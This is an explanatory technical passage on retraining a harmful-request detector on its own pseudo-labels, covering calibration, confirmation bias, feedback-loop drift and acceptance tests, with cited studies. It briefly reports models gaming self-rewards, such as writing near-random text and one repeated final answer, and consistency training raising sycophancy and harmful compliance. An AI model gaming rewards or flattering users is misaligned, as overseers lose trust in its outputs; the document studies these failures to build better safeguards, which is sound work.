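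The same difference matters for a detector. Suppose the 40 plain messages that the example detector misses are all about one type of fraud, and it catches no plain message of that type. If a developer writes ten disguised versions of each of the 600 plain messages and uses every pair, 400 of the 6,000 pairs will train the detector to answer "harmless". Those 400 are only about 7% of the pairs, but they include every pair about this type of fraud.

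Filtering out those 400 pairs stops training from reinforcing the mistake, but it also leaves no pairs about the fraud, so the detector will probably keep missing it in both plain and disguised form.

The filter depends on the developer knowing that the plain requests are harmful. Irpan and colleagues knew this because they took theirs from a collection of harmful prompts. If the developer draws plain messages from unlabeled traffic instead, a "harmless" verdict could be correct or a miss. This is a particular problem for the harmless pairs that protect against over-refusal. Those should come from messages that people have checked, since a harmful message among them would teach the detector to pass every disguised version of it.

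### Correcting stable errors first

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* recommends using supervised training or reinforcement learning from human feedback to fix faults like sycophancy before consistency training. Its main evidence is a comparison between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The five methods that generate new answers raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version that had already had instruction tuning and training on human feedback.

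This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The researchers deliberately made both versions sycophantic before applying the methods, so they didn't test what happens when a developer removes a fault and then trains for consistency. The experiment also covers only one fault in one small model. Earlier training on human feedback seems to have protected the model in some more general way, and other companies' training may not provide that protection.

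The paraphrasing test described earlier can also find stable errors. In that example, the detector flagged at least one paraphrase for 210 of the 280 misses, and consistency training can use the flagged version as the target. For the other 70, the detector flagged no version, so it needs to learn from human labels before its own output can serve as a target.

Models still need to be tested again after their known faults are corrected. On StrongREJECT, a test of how far models comply with harmful requests, the average score of the deliberately misaligned models rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The scores were still low, but compliance increased in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers therefore recommend adversarial testing both before and after consistency training, especially when moving to a model of a different size.

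### Balancing the anchors by group

If strong groups supply most of the anchors, the developer can limit how many each group contributes. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tried this on a male/female face classifier that mislabeled most women in a mainly East Asian test set. After each round of pseudo-labeling, they kept equal numbers of confident "male" and "female" labels.

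| Training | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| Balanced pseudo-labels | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |

Balancing raised the result for women by 23 points over ordinary pseudo-labels but lowered it for men by 15. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A detector's developer would face the same choice between better performance on plain messages and better performance on disguised ones.

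The method also assumes that the unlabeled pool is reasonably balanced. When Dong and colleagues used a pool containing only East Asian women, balancing the labels lowered overall accuracy from 81.3% to 71.6%, and accuracy on women from 74.6% to 44.1%. Every "male" label in that pool was wrong, and balancing made those labels half the training data. Taking equal numbers of "harmful" and "harmless" labels could cause a similar problem in the example pool, where 99% of messages are harmless.

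Balancing the anchors between kinds of harmful message is closer to what a detector needs, but it can bring in more false alarms. Suppose 60 of the example detector's 150 false alarms look disguised. Then 40 of the 100 disguised-looking messages it flags are harmful, compared with 560 of the 650 plain-looking ones. Taking equal numbers from the two groups would lower the share of correct anchors from 80% to 63%. The developer should therefore have people check the disguised-looking anchors before giving them more weight.

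Balancing also requires knowing which group each case belongs to, though an approximate answer may be enough. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a separate model to predict each speaker's gender and reweighted the training data accordingly. This reduced the gap in recall between men and women by 29%, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. For disguised messages, a language model could probably sort flagged messages by style, though it may miss the disguises that fool the detector.

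In the Jigsaw experiment, balancing only the human-labeled comments left two of the eight groups with negative benefit ratios. Balancing the unlabeled comments too reduced that to one. Zhu and colleagues point out that the second step isn't practical, because it requires knowing the groups and true labels of the unlabeled data.

### Spending human labels on weak groups

Adding human labels did more to even out the results. With balanced data and 800 human labels instead of 400, none of the eight Jigsaw groups lost accuracy. As the number of labels grew from 200 to 1,200, average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 73.5%, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups fell from 29.6 to 6.9 points. Zhu and colleagues divided the labels evenly among the groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the labels would help if most of them went to the weak groups.

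Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which machine labels people should replace. One chose the least certain labels. The other had the model label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and chose the labels that changed. On the hate-speech tweets, replacing the least certain labels raised macro-F1 from 56.5 to 61.4, while replacing the labels that changed raised it to 74.1, close to the 75.2 from using only human labels. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

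Neither rule finds stable errors, because a labeler that confidently gives the same wrong verdict every time passes both checks. Training is most likely to reinforce these errors. To find them, reviewers have to sample messages by group, including those on which the detector is confident and consistent.

The new labels also need enough weight in training, or wrong pseudo-labels on similar messages will outweigh them. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes this as pseudo-labels causing a model to ignore the trusted labels from a minority group. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which compares pseudo-labels with human labels on the same cases and uses the difference to correct the training loss on the rest. The accuracy of the correction depends on the human-labeled sample, so that sample has to include the weak group.

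Measuring each group separately can mislead when the test messages differ between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four hate-speech classifiers built on language models and found that they seemed to over-flag some groups more than others. Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some of the groups. A detector can likewise appear weak on a group because the test messages for that group are harder, so the developer should compare groups on similar messages where possible.

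Measuring recall on a small group also takes a lot of labels. With 200 confirmed disguised messages, a recall of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, too large to reveal a drop from 10% to 9%. Running the old and new detectors on the same 200 messages gives a more precise comparison, because only the messages that the two detectors classify differently affect the result.

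## Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

Training a detector on its own predictions makes it assign them higher confidence, including the wrong ones. This makes consistent errors harder to correct and the detector's scores less reliable for choosing which predictions to trust in the next round.

### What a case's own verdict can teach

A two-class detector gives each message a raw score *s* and converts it to a probability of harm, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the training label is "harmful", the cross-entropy loss is −log *p*. Since *p* changes with *s* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), the gradient of the loss is

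d(−log *p*)/d*s* = −(1/*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = *p* − 1

Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient. Because *p* is always below 1, the gradient is negative, so the score rises. When the label is "harmless", the gradient is *p*, which is positive, so the score falls.

Suppose the detector gives two messages a 70% chance of being harmful and flags both, one correctly and one by mistake. With its own verdicts as hard labels, both messages have a gradient of −0.3, so training pushes both probabilities toward 100%. The gradient doesn't depend on whether the verdict was correct, and it shrinks as the probability approaches 100% but never changes sign.

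A soft label *q* gives a gradient of *p* − *q*, where *p* is the detector's current probability of "harmful", so the gradient is zero when *q* = *p*. The gradient is also zero on average if the developer draws a hard label at random, choosing "harmful" with probability *p*, because *p*(*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 0. The extra confidence therefore comes from rounding a prediction such as 70% up to a label of 100%.

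To improve on an input, the detector needs information beyond its own verdict on that input. This can come from a better look at the case, such as FixMatch's cleaner view or Martin and Roger's longer reasoning. It can also come from training on other cases, which can affect the verdict on this one because all cases share the same weights.

In a linear detector, one training step on message *i* changes the score of message *j* by

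η × (*y_i* − *p_i*) × (*x_i* · *x_j*)

Here η is the step size, *y_i* is the label (1 for "harmful", 0 for "harmless"), and *x_i* · *x_j* measures how similar the two messages' features are. Suppose a miss has a probability of 0.30, the wrong label "harmless" and a similarity of 1 to itself. Its own label lowers its score by 0.30η. Ten hits, each with a probability of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.2 to the miss, raise it by 10 × 0.20 × 0.2 × η = 0.40η, so the miss's score rises by 0.10η overall despite its wrong label.

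*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured this effect in language models that train on their own majority answers to math problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but by a first-order estimate, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

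Wrong labels cancel out only if their errors are unrelated. Randomly reversing 20% of the true rewards left the expected direction of training unchanged, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 to the correct direction, where 1 means identical. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length cut the cosine to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule pointed training slightly away from the correct direction. A detector that misses disguised requests because it relies on blunt wording also makes related errors.

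### Measuring the gap

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the messages it scores at 0.8, for example, 80% should be harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts cases into bins by score and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins (*n_g* / *n*) × |share harmful in bin *g* − average score in bin *g*|

Here *n_g* is the number of cases in the bin and *n* is the total number of cases. For a model with more than two possible answers, the score is its confidence in its chosen answer, and the share of correct answers replaces the share of harmful cases.

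Suppose these are the results for the top bin before and after a developer trains a detector on its own detections.

| Cases scored above 0.9 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 500 |
| Harmful | 180 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Harmless | 20 | 150 |
| Average score | 0.90 to 1 | 0.97 |
| Gap | at most 10 points | 27 points |

The detector now gives high scores to 170 more harmful messages. But a developer who trusted the scores would expect only 15 of the 500 high-scoring messages to be harmless, and 150 are. If these 500 became the anchors for the next round, 30% of them would be wrong, compared with 10% before.

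The 27-point gap in this bin would barely affect expected calibration error in ordinary traffic, because the bin holds only 0.5% of the 100,000 messages and so adds less than 0.14 points to the total. A detector that scored every message at exactly 1% would have no calibration error in the example pool, but it would be useless because its scores would not distinguish between messages. A developer should therefore look at the top bins separately, and also check how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones.

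### Confirmation bias in classifiers

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls a network's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 human labels and pseudo-labels for the remaining images, and tested two fixes. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. The second puts at least 16 human-labeled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contained about one.

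| Training | Error, 500 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without repairs | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Minimum of 16 labeled images | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a slightly different setup, training on the 500 human labels alone gave an error of about 44%, so the unrepaired pseudo-labels probably raised the error. The network's confidence in its wrong predictions also rose a lot during training, and the repairs reduced this rise.

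Arazo and colleagues used soft labels throughout, but their gradient wasn't exactly zero because the labels came from the previous pass through the data and didn't quite match the network's current output. The soft labels still gave the network so little guidance that the researchers added a loss term rewarding confident predictions.

Botzer, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *TK-KNN*, found a similar problem in text. Their classifiers sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted, and were retrained on their own labels for up to 30 cycles. With a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.95, accuracy improved for the first few cycles, then fell as easy classes came to dominate the pseudo-labels. On a dataset with 151 classes and human labels for 1% of the training data, the cutoff gave 39.1% accuracy. Taking the same number of labels from each class, and ranking candidates partly by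 their similarity to human-labeled examples, gave 53.7%. They attribute the decline to overconfidence in the easy classes, but their main evidence is accuracy rather than calibration.

Calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves. In *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, Joo and Klabjan (2024) adapted image classifiers to new kinds of images without labels. One classifier, trained on synthetic images, had to recognize real ones. Self-training raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 67.8%, but its calibration error grew during training. The worked bin shows the same pattern, and a detector's developer should expect it when attackers invent new disguises.

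### Language models that train on their own votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter math model for agreeing with the majority vote among its own 32 answers to each problem. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about double the starting level. On two of three training sets, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on true answers.

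The third set had about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent this. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence, and tuned each separately. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

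Their theory shows why. If *p* is the probability of the current majority answer, the best response to the reward would raise it to

*p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would go to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps move only part of the way, but in the same direction. As with the detector's gradient, the formula has no term for whether the answer is right. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, on the assumption that the majority never changes.

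In one experiment, a small model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, its answer stayed the same and only its confidence rose. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training the model on six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong still taught it to solve two other problems. This is further evidence that training on some cases can help with others. However, those two were the same problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were favorable tests.

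The early gains are mostly in reliability. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points gained by training on true answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 tries rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. The model had mainly learned to give its majority answer more often. For a detector, this would help with messages it catches on most tries, but much less with those it usually misses.

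### More confidence without more knowledge

Confidence can also rise without a gain in accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They then tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The starting model was already badly overconfident, so Sumit and colleagues first rescaled its scores to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the final model's confidence was about 5 points too high. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, which are the cases a developer would usually choose as anchors.

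The model trained on random samples of its own answers, so by the earlier argument its confidence should have stayed the same on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the rise to two ways the training differed from what that argument assumes. Training went over each answer twice, which pulled the model toward that particular answer, and the sampling left out unlikely words. When they removed both, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat, though they ran this version only once.

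Some overconfidence comes from the training method rather than wrong labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models more overconfident even when the rewards came from verified answers. Replacing pseudo-labels with true ones may therefore not be enough to keep a detector calibrated.

### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Suppose a developer runs the example detector, which misses 40% of harmful messages, ten times on every message and trusts any verdict that all ten runs share. If the runs made independent errors, all ten would miss the same harmful message with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But if the detector gives the same verdict every time, all ten runs miss the same 40% of harmful messages, and the developer treats those messages as confirmed harmless.

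Real models fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. Even with unlimited runs, the figure never exceeds 2.

Asking the model to check its own verdict has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies instruction-tuned models' overconfidence in their own answers as a basic cause of their poor calibration.

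Training on majority votes makes agreement even weaker evidence of accuracy, because it rewards agreement directly. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked how often a model's answers matched the majority as it trained on competition problems. That share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true ones, without a matching gain in accuracy. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model reached the correct answers to two science questions in its reasoning, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. It earned full reward because all its other attempts also ended in "0".

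Agreement is more informative when the inputs differ. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable in tests where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, but the method would still reward an error that the model repeats across every version.

### Repairs during training

Soft labels remove the automatic push toward certainty, but the detector learns nothing from them unless something else changes too, and they help little when the labeler is already overconfident.

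Mixup trains the detector on intermediate targets. For example, a blend of 60% of a harmful case and 40% of a harmless one gets a target of 0.6. Text can't be blended directly the way images can, so methods for text blend the internal representations instead, with less consistent results. Botzer and colleagues tested one such method, MixText, which also trains on texts translated into another language and back. On banking requests with 5% of the data labeled, it reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for training on human labels alone. On the 151-class dataset with 1% labeled, it reached 12.9%, compared with 27.4%.

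A minimum share of human-labeled cases keeps some correct guidance in every batch, but setting it too high can increase error. When Arazo and colleagues raised the minimum from 16 to 64 labeled images per batch, the error with mixup and 500 labels rose from 13.7% to 19.4%. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of a model's own answers with reference answers, the model became underconfident by 19 points, with no clear gain in accuracy.

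Joo and Klabjan combine predictions from different points in training. Their method keeps a running tally of the network's past predictions for each example, counting only those whose confidence was above average when they were made. The training target is 70% the current prediction and 30% this tally. Every counted prediction has equal weight, since weighting by raw confidence would favor the latest and most overconfident ones. On a set of household objects in four visual styles, calibration error fell from 23.2% with ordinary self-training to 19.7%, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.9%, but the network was still badly overconfident.

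Their theorem gives the conditions under which the tally should correct mistakes. If more than half of the counted verdicts on a case are right on average, and their errors are independent, the chance that the tally is wrong shrinks exponentially as verdicts accumulate. If 70% are right, the bound on that chance is about 4% after 100 verdicts. But successive versions of one network do not make independent errors, and if every version confidently passes the same disguised request, the tally will confirm the mistake instead of correcting it.

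Fixing the labels in advance keeps the votes from drifting with the model. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority votes from the original model, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The labels still contain the original model's shared errors, but later training can't add new ones.

### Recalibrating afterwards

The developer can also correct the scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a constant *T* chosen on human-labeled cases. In the worked bin, a *T* of about 4.1 would lower a score of 0.97 to 0.70, the true share of harmful messages.

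A single temperature fits a rare class poorly because it pulls every score toward 50%. The same *T* would raise a score of 1% to 25%, though nearly all messages with that score are harmless. The developer should therefore add a constant shift to the formula or recalibrate only the high-scoring messages. If the developer labels 100 random messages from the top bin, the 70% estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points. These labels should be separate from the audit set.

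The correction also goes out of date as training continues. Sumit and colleagues updated it each round without new labels by choosing the temperature that restored the model's original average uncertainty. In all but one of the training setups they tried, calibration error was within 0.01 of what they got by refitting on labels. But the method needs some labels at the start to calibrate the model, and it could also fail if the incoming messages became harder to judge.

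Recalibrating with a single temperature can't change how the detector ranks messages. A false alarm that scored higher than a hit still does, so recall at a fixed false-alarm rate stays the same, and the 150 harmless messages remain mixed in with the 350 harmful ones.

Recalibration also can't fix errors that differ between kinds of message, a limit that *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes for temperature scaling. Suppose 300 of the 500 messages look plain and 270 of those are harmful, while the other 200 look disguised and 80 of those are harmful. If both kinds have scores near 0.97, recalibration moves them all to about 0.70. That is correct on average, but 20 points too low for the plain messages and 30 points too high for the disguised ones. Correcting each kind separately would solve this if the developer could tell them apart and label enough of each.

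Improving the ranking requires a change in training. Sumit and colleagues tried focal loss, which gives less weight to words the model already predicts confidently. With focal loss, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 70% for standard self-training. The model became underconfident by 13 points, but rescaling without labels corrected most of this error. Training only on the more confident half of the model's answers made overconfidence worse in a single run.

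## Repeating the loop and deciding when to stop

Many of the guarantees described so far cover a single round of training. When a developer repeats the loop, each version of the detector labels training data for the next, so a mistake in one round can affect the labels in every later one. Human labels also become a smaller share of the data. If a developer starts with 10,000 human labels, then adds 1,000 human labels and 9,000 pseudo-labels per round, only 18% of the labels are human after ten rounds.

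### How far a bias can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes a loop of this kind. The first model trains on human-labeled cases. Each round adds *m* new human-labeled cases and *k* cases labeled by the current model to the dataset, and a new model then trains on all the data collected so far. Existing labels are not revised.

The analysis tracks one statistic of the labels, such as the share of disguised requests labeled "harmless". Amplification is the gap between that share in the model's labels and in human labels. A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ, if its models' labels differ from their training data by at most δ on this statistic, on average. The property concerns the labels a model gives, whereas the calibration error discussed earlier concerns its scores. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, then in every round

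amplification ≤ [(*m* + *k*) / *m*] × δ

With an error of 2 points, using 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels per round allows up to 20 points of amplification, while using equal numbers of each allows only 4.

The bias has a limit because the human labels added each round offset part of the model's error. Suppose the dataset already overstates the "harmless" share by 18 percentage points. The next model adds 2 points, so its 9,000 labels overstate the share by 20. The 1,000 human labels don't overstate it, so the average across all 10,000 new labels is 18 points. The new data is then as biased as the old data, and the bias stops growing.

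Drift can take a long time to build up. With 10,000 human labels at the start, a more detailed version of the bound allows only about 5.3 points of drift after ten rounds, so a loop that looks safe then may still have most of its drift ahead. Without new human labels, the bound keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

For a rare class, the share of disguised requests labeled "harmless" is more informative than the overall share of "harmless" labels. Only 1% of the example pool is harmful, so a 2-point bias in the overall share could erase the class.

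### Sampled labels and top-choice labels

Whether δ is small depends partly on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs in which nobody could tell whether a woman is a nurse or a doctor, and two-thirds are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the most probable label will label every new photograph "nurse". A model that samples from its probabilities will label two-thirds of them "nurse", which preserves the original share.

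In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds, with 1,000 human-written and 4,000 model-written completions added each round. The average number of quotation marks per completion, used as a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most likely text. The increase with beam search exceeded the bound because δ was estimated from the first model alone, and nothing guarantees that δ stays that small under beam search.

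A high share of human labels doesn't help much if δ is large. In photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were labeled "female", the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half.

If a detector estimates that each message in a group has a 30% chance of being harmful, choosing the more likely label marks them all harmless, while sampling the labels marks about 30% of them harmful. Sampling keeps the estimate from drifting but doesn't improve it, and many of the individual labels are wrong.

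The bound also doesn't cover a developer who keeps only confident detections. It assumes that new cases come from the same distribution in every round and that all of them enter the dataset. Taori and Hashimoto note that self-training differs because the model can select its examples. Disguised messages are already underrepresented among the example detector's hits, and a strict cutoff would make that worse. A δ measured on ordinary traffic is therefore not a reliable guide to training on such a selection. Attackers who change their disguises also violate the bound's assumptions, because they change the distribution of new cases.

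### Two loops that drifted

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read web pages to collect facts, such as which words name cities or birds. NELL started with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories and 55 relations. Several extraction methods proposed new facts, NELL accepted the best-supported ones, and each method then retrained on the accepted facts. In 67 days, NELL completed 66 rounds and accepted 242,453 facts.

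| Rounds | Facts accepted | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

NELL's category of baked goods shows this drift. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies", and from web text about browser cookies it learned that the words before "are enabled in" name a baked good. That pattern then picked out "persistent cookies". A second method, which looked at the form of words, favored anything ending in "cookies", so the two methods agreed and NELL accepted the phrase. Their errors were related, although Carlson and colleagues had wanted methods whose errors were not.

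Precision for record labels stayed at 100% in samples of 25, but precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, largely because of casino spam. NELL accepted more card games in the last third of the run (2,472) than in the first two-thirds, so the category would have seemed to be doing well if judged only by the number of new facts.

NELL never withdrew a fact it had accepted, unlike Yarowsky's algorithm, which could return a case to the unlabeled pool. Carlson and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the easy facts running out and part to mistakes that led to further mistakes. They proposed 10 to 15 minutes of human input a day. During the run, people had only approved or rejected the inference rules that one of the methods suggested.

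A detector for malicious Android apps, introduced in *DroidEvolver* (2019), failed more abruptly. It updates itself without true labels. Its test data contained 33,294 harmless apps and 34,722 malicious ones, a far higher share of malware than a real app store would have. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) reexamined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), the detector's performance dropped suddenly and severely once the share of malware was realistic. The cause was self-poisoning, in which a detector's wrong pseudo-labels corrupt its later versions. An improved version by Kan and colleagues also deteriorated quickly when it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

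This is unsurprising given how the system updated itself. It combined five simple models, and when one disagreed with their weighted vote, it retrained that model, treating the vote as the truth. If one model caught a new family of malware and the other four missed it, the update would train the model that caught it to miss it too.

*MORPH* (2024) retested the improved version on newer apps and found that its updates lowered F1 by 2.65% compared with not updating the models. *MORPH*'s own method uses a neural network and fills half of every training batch with the original human-labeled apps. It raised F1 by about 4% on the same data, with slight self-poisoning toward the end. Replacing every other round of human labeling with pseudo-labels gave about the same performance as using human labels every round. But if the detector recognizes no member of a new malware family, it has no correct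 pseudo-labels for that family to learn from, and *MORPH* concludes that people then have to label some of the family's apps.

### A loop in a deployed safety classifier

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats the loop without letting the detector label its own training data. Since April 2026, it has been the main way the security company Sangfor updates the classifier that screens traffic for its customers' language models. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process.

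Each round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new type of miss and collect at least 30 examples. For a new disguise, a language model works out the rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to already labeled plain requests, both harmful and harmless. Other automated steps check the results and concentrate the training set on cases that the deployed classifier gets wrong. Reversing that last step made the updated classifier worse.

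The classifier's mistakes therefore affect which cases it trains on, but not their labels. This removes the main route to self-poisoning, but it also means Sangfor's results are not evidence that a detector can safely label its successor's training data. The system still depends on someone noticing what the classifier misses, so it groups messages that are far from anything in the training data and sends any group of 30 or more to the security staff. This should find new topics, but probably not requests disguised as ordinary traffic.

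### An acceptance test for each round

NELL's declining precision shows why a developer should test every new version before it labels anything. The developer should run the current detector and the retrained candidate on the same audit set, so that a difference in their results can't come from one having easier messages.

Suppose the audit set contains 200 harmful messages in the same proportions as traffic. The current detector catches 120 and misses 80. The candidate catches 40 of those 80 but misses 12 of the 120, so recall rises from 60% to 74%.

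Only the 52 messages on which the two differ count. If the detectors were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the developer should expect about 26 of each. The standard paired test, McNemar's test, divides the difference by its expected spread:

*z* = (40 − 12) / √(40 + 12) = 28 / 7.2 ≈ 3.9

By an exact calculation, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 1 in 8,000. The improvement in recall is therefore almost certainly real, but its size is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 21 points. If reviewers deliberately sampled more misses than hits, the developer has to weight the counts before estimating recall in traffic.

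The next step is to break the result down by kind of message. The same 40 gains and 12 losses could look like this.

| Kind of message | Number | Caught before | Newly caught | Newly lost | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 120 | 112 | 4 | 6 | 110 |
| Fictional framing | 50 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 35 |
| Technical jargon | 30 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 148 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in one kind of disguise, and the candidate catches fewer than half as many jargon messages as before. But only eight verdicts changed, and a split at least as uneven as two to six would happen by chance about 29% of the time. The right response is to label more jargon messages before deciding. If 90 of them showed the same pattern, that probability would be about 2%.

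### What the extra hits cost

Higher recall alone can't justify accepting the candidate. Suppose that in a fresh pool of 100,000 messages, hits rise from 600 to 800 and false alarms rise from 150 to 300 at the threshold the developer uses. Precision falls from 80% to 73%, and only 200 of the 350 additional flags (57%) are hits.

Reviewers can measure this directly by reading the 1,100 messages the candidate flags. A random audit would be much less efficient, because a sample of 2,000 harmless messages would contain about three false alarms from the old detector and six from the new one, which is too few to compare.

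Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. Another 150 may matter little if a person reviews each one, but automatic blocking would make legitimate requests fail for 150 more people. The developer should also raise the candidate's threshold until it makes only 150 false alarms again. If it then catches 690 harmful messages, 90 of the 200 extra detections come from being better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, and the other 110 depend on accepting more false alarms.

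If the scores will choose the next anchors, the developer should also recheck the calibration of the highest scores for each kind of message.

### A control without the anchors

A candidate can also improve for reasons unrelated to its anchors, such as more training steps. To check for this, the developer can train a control in the same way but without the anchor signal. For relabeling, the control gets the same human labels and number of steps but no pseudo-labels. For consistency training, the control can train on plain prompts with its own answers, as in the experiments by Chua and colleagues. For contrastive training, the control can use pairs matched only by class.

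Suppose the control newly catches 15 of the 200 audit messages and loses 9, for a net gain of 6. The candidate's net gain is 28, so the anchors probably account for most of the improvement. A paired test between the candidate and the control would show how sure the developer can be of this. If the control does as well as the candidate, further rounds with the same anchors are hard to justify.

### Keeping the test honest over many rounds

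An automatic gate can enforce some of these checks. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a document classifier that retrains on labels from a language model. The system rejects a new version if F1 falls on any class the developer has marked as critical, or if performance falls on a fixed test set that is never used for training. To test the first rule, they mislabeled 60% of the business articles in a news dataset. F1 on that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the gate blocked the new version.

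Almost any acceptance rule would catch a fall that large. Small changes are harder to judge, because a rule that forbids any measured decline will often reject good candidates by chance. If a candidate is exactly as good as its predecessor on five critical classes, its measured score will fall on at least one of them about 97% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Allowing a margin fixes this, but small losses can then accumulate. A loss of one point per round stays within a one-point margin every time and adds up to ten points over ten rounds. The developer should therefore compare each candidate with the original detector as well as with the previous version.

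Repeatedly using the same audit set makes its results less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates that are no better than the current detector, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. Reserving part of the audit set for a final check reduces this risk. Traffic also changes over time, and Răduță and colleagues did not test their fixed set under those conditions. A developer can keep one part of the audit set fixed to check whether the detector has lost old abilities, and regularly refresh another part to measure how it does on current messages.

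Near-copies of a training message can make an audit set too easy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, keeps all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split between development and test data. A stronger model labels new cases without seeing the filter's verdicts. The developers then have the disagreements checked independently, along with a sample of the agreements, because both models can make the same mistake.

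### When to stop and what to undo

The developer should choose limits before the first round, since a rising average makes it tempting to excuse a bad sign later.

| Sign | Response | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Checked precision of the newest pseudo-labels falls below a floor | Stop adding pseudo-labels | Drift, as in NELL |
| Recall on any kind of message falls clearly below the original detector's | Reject the candidate | Losses that the average hides |
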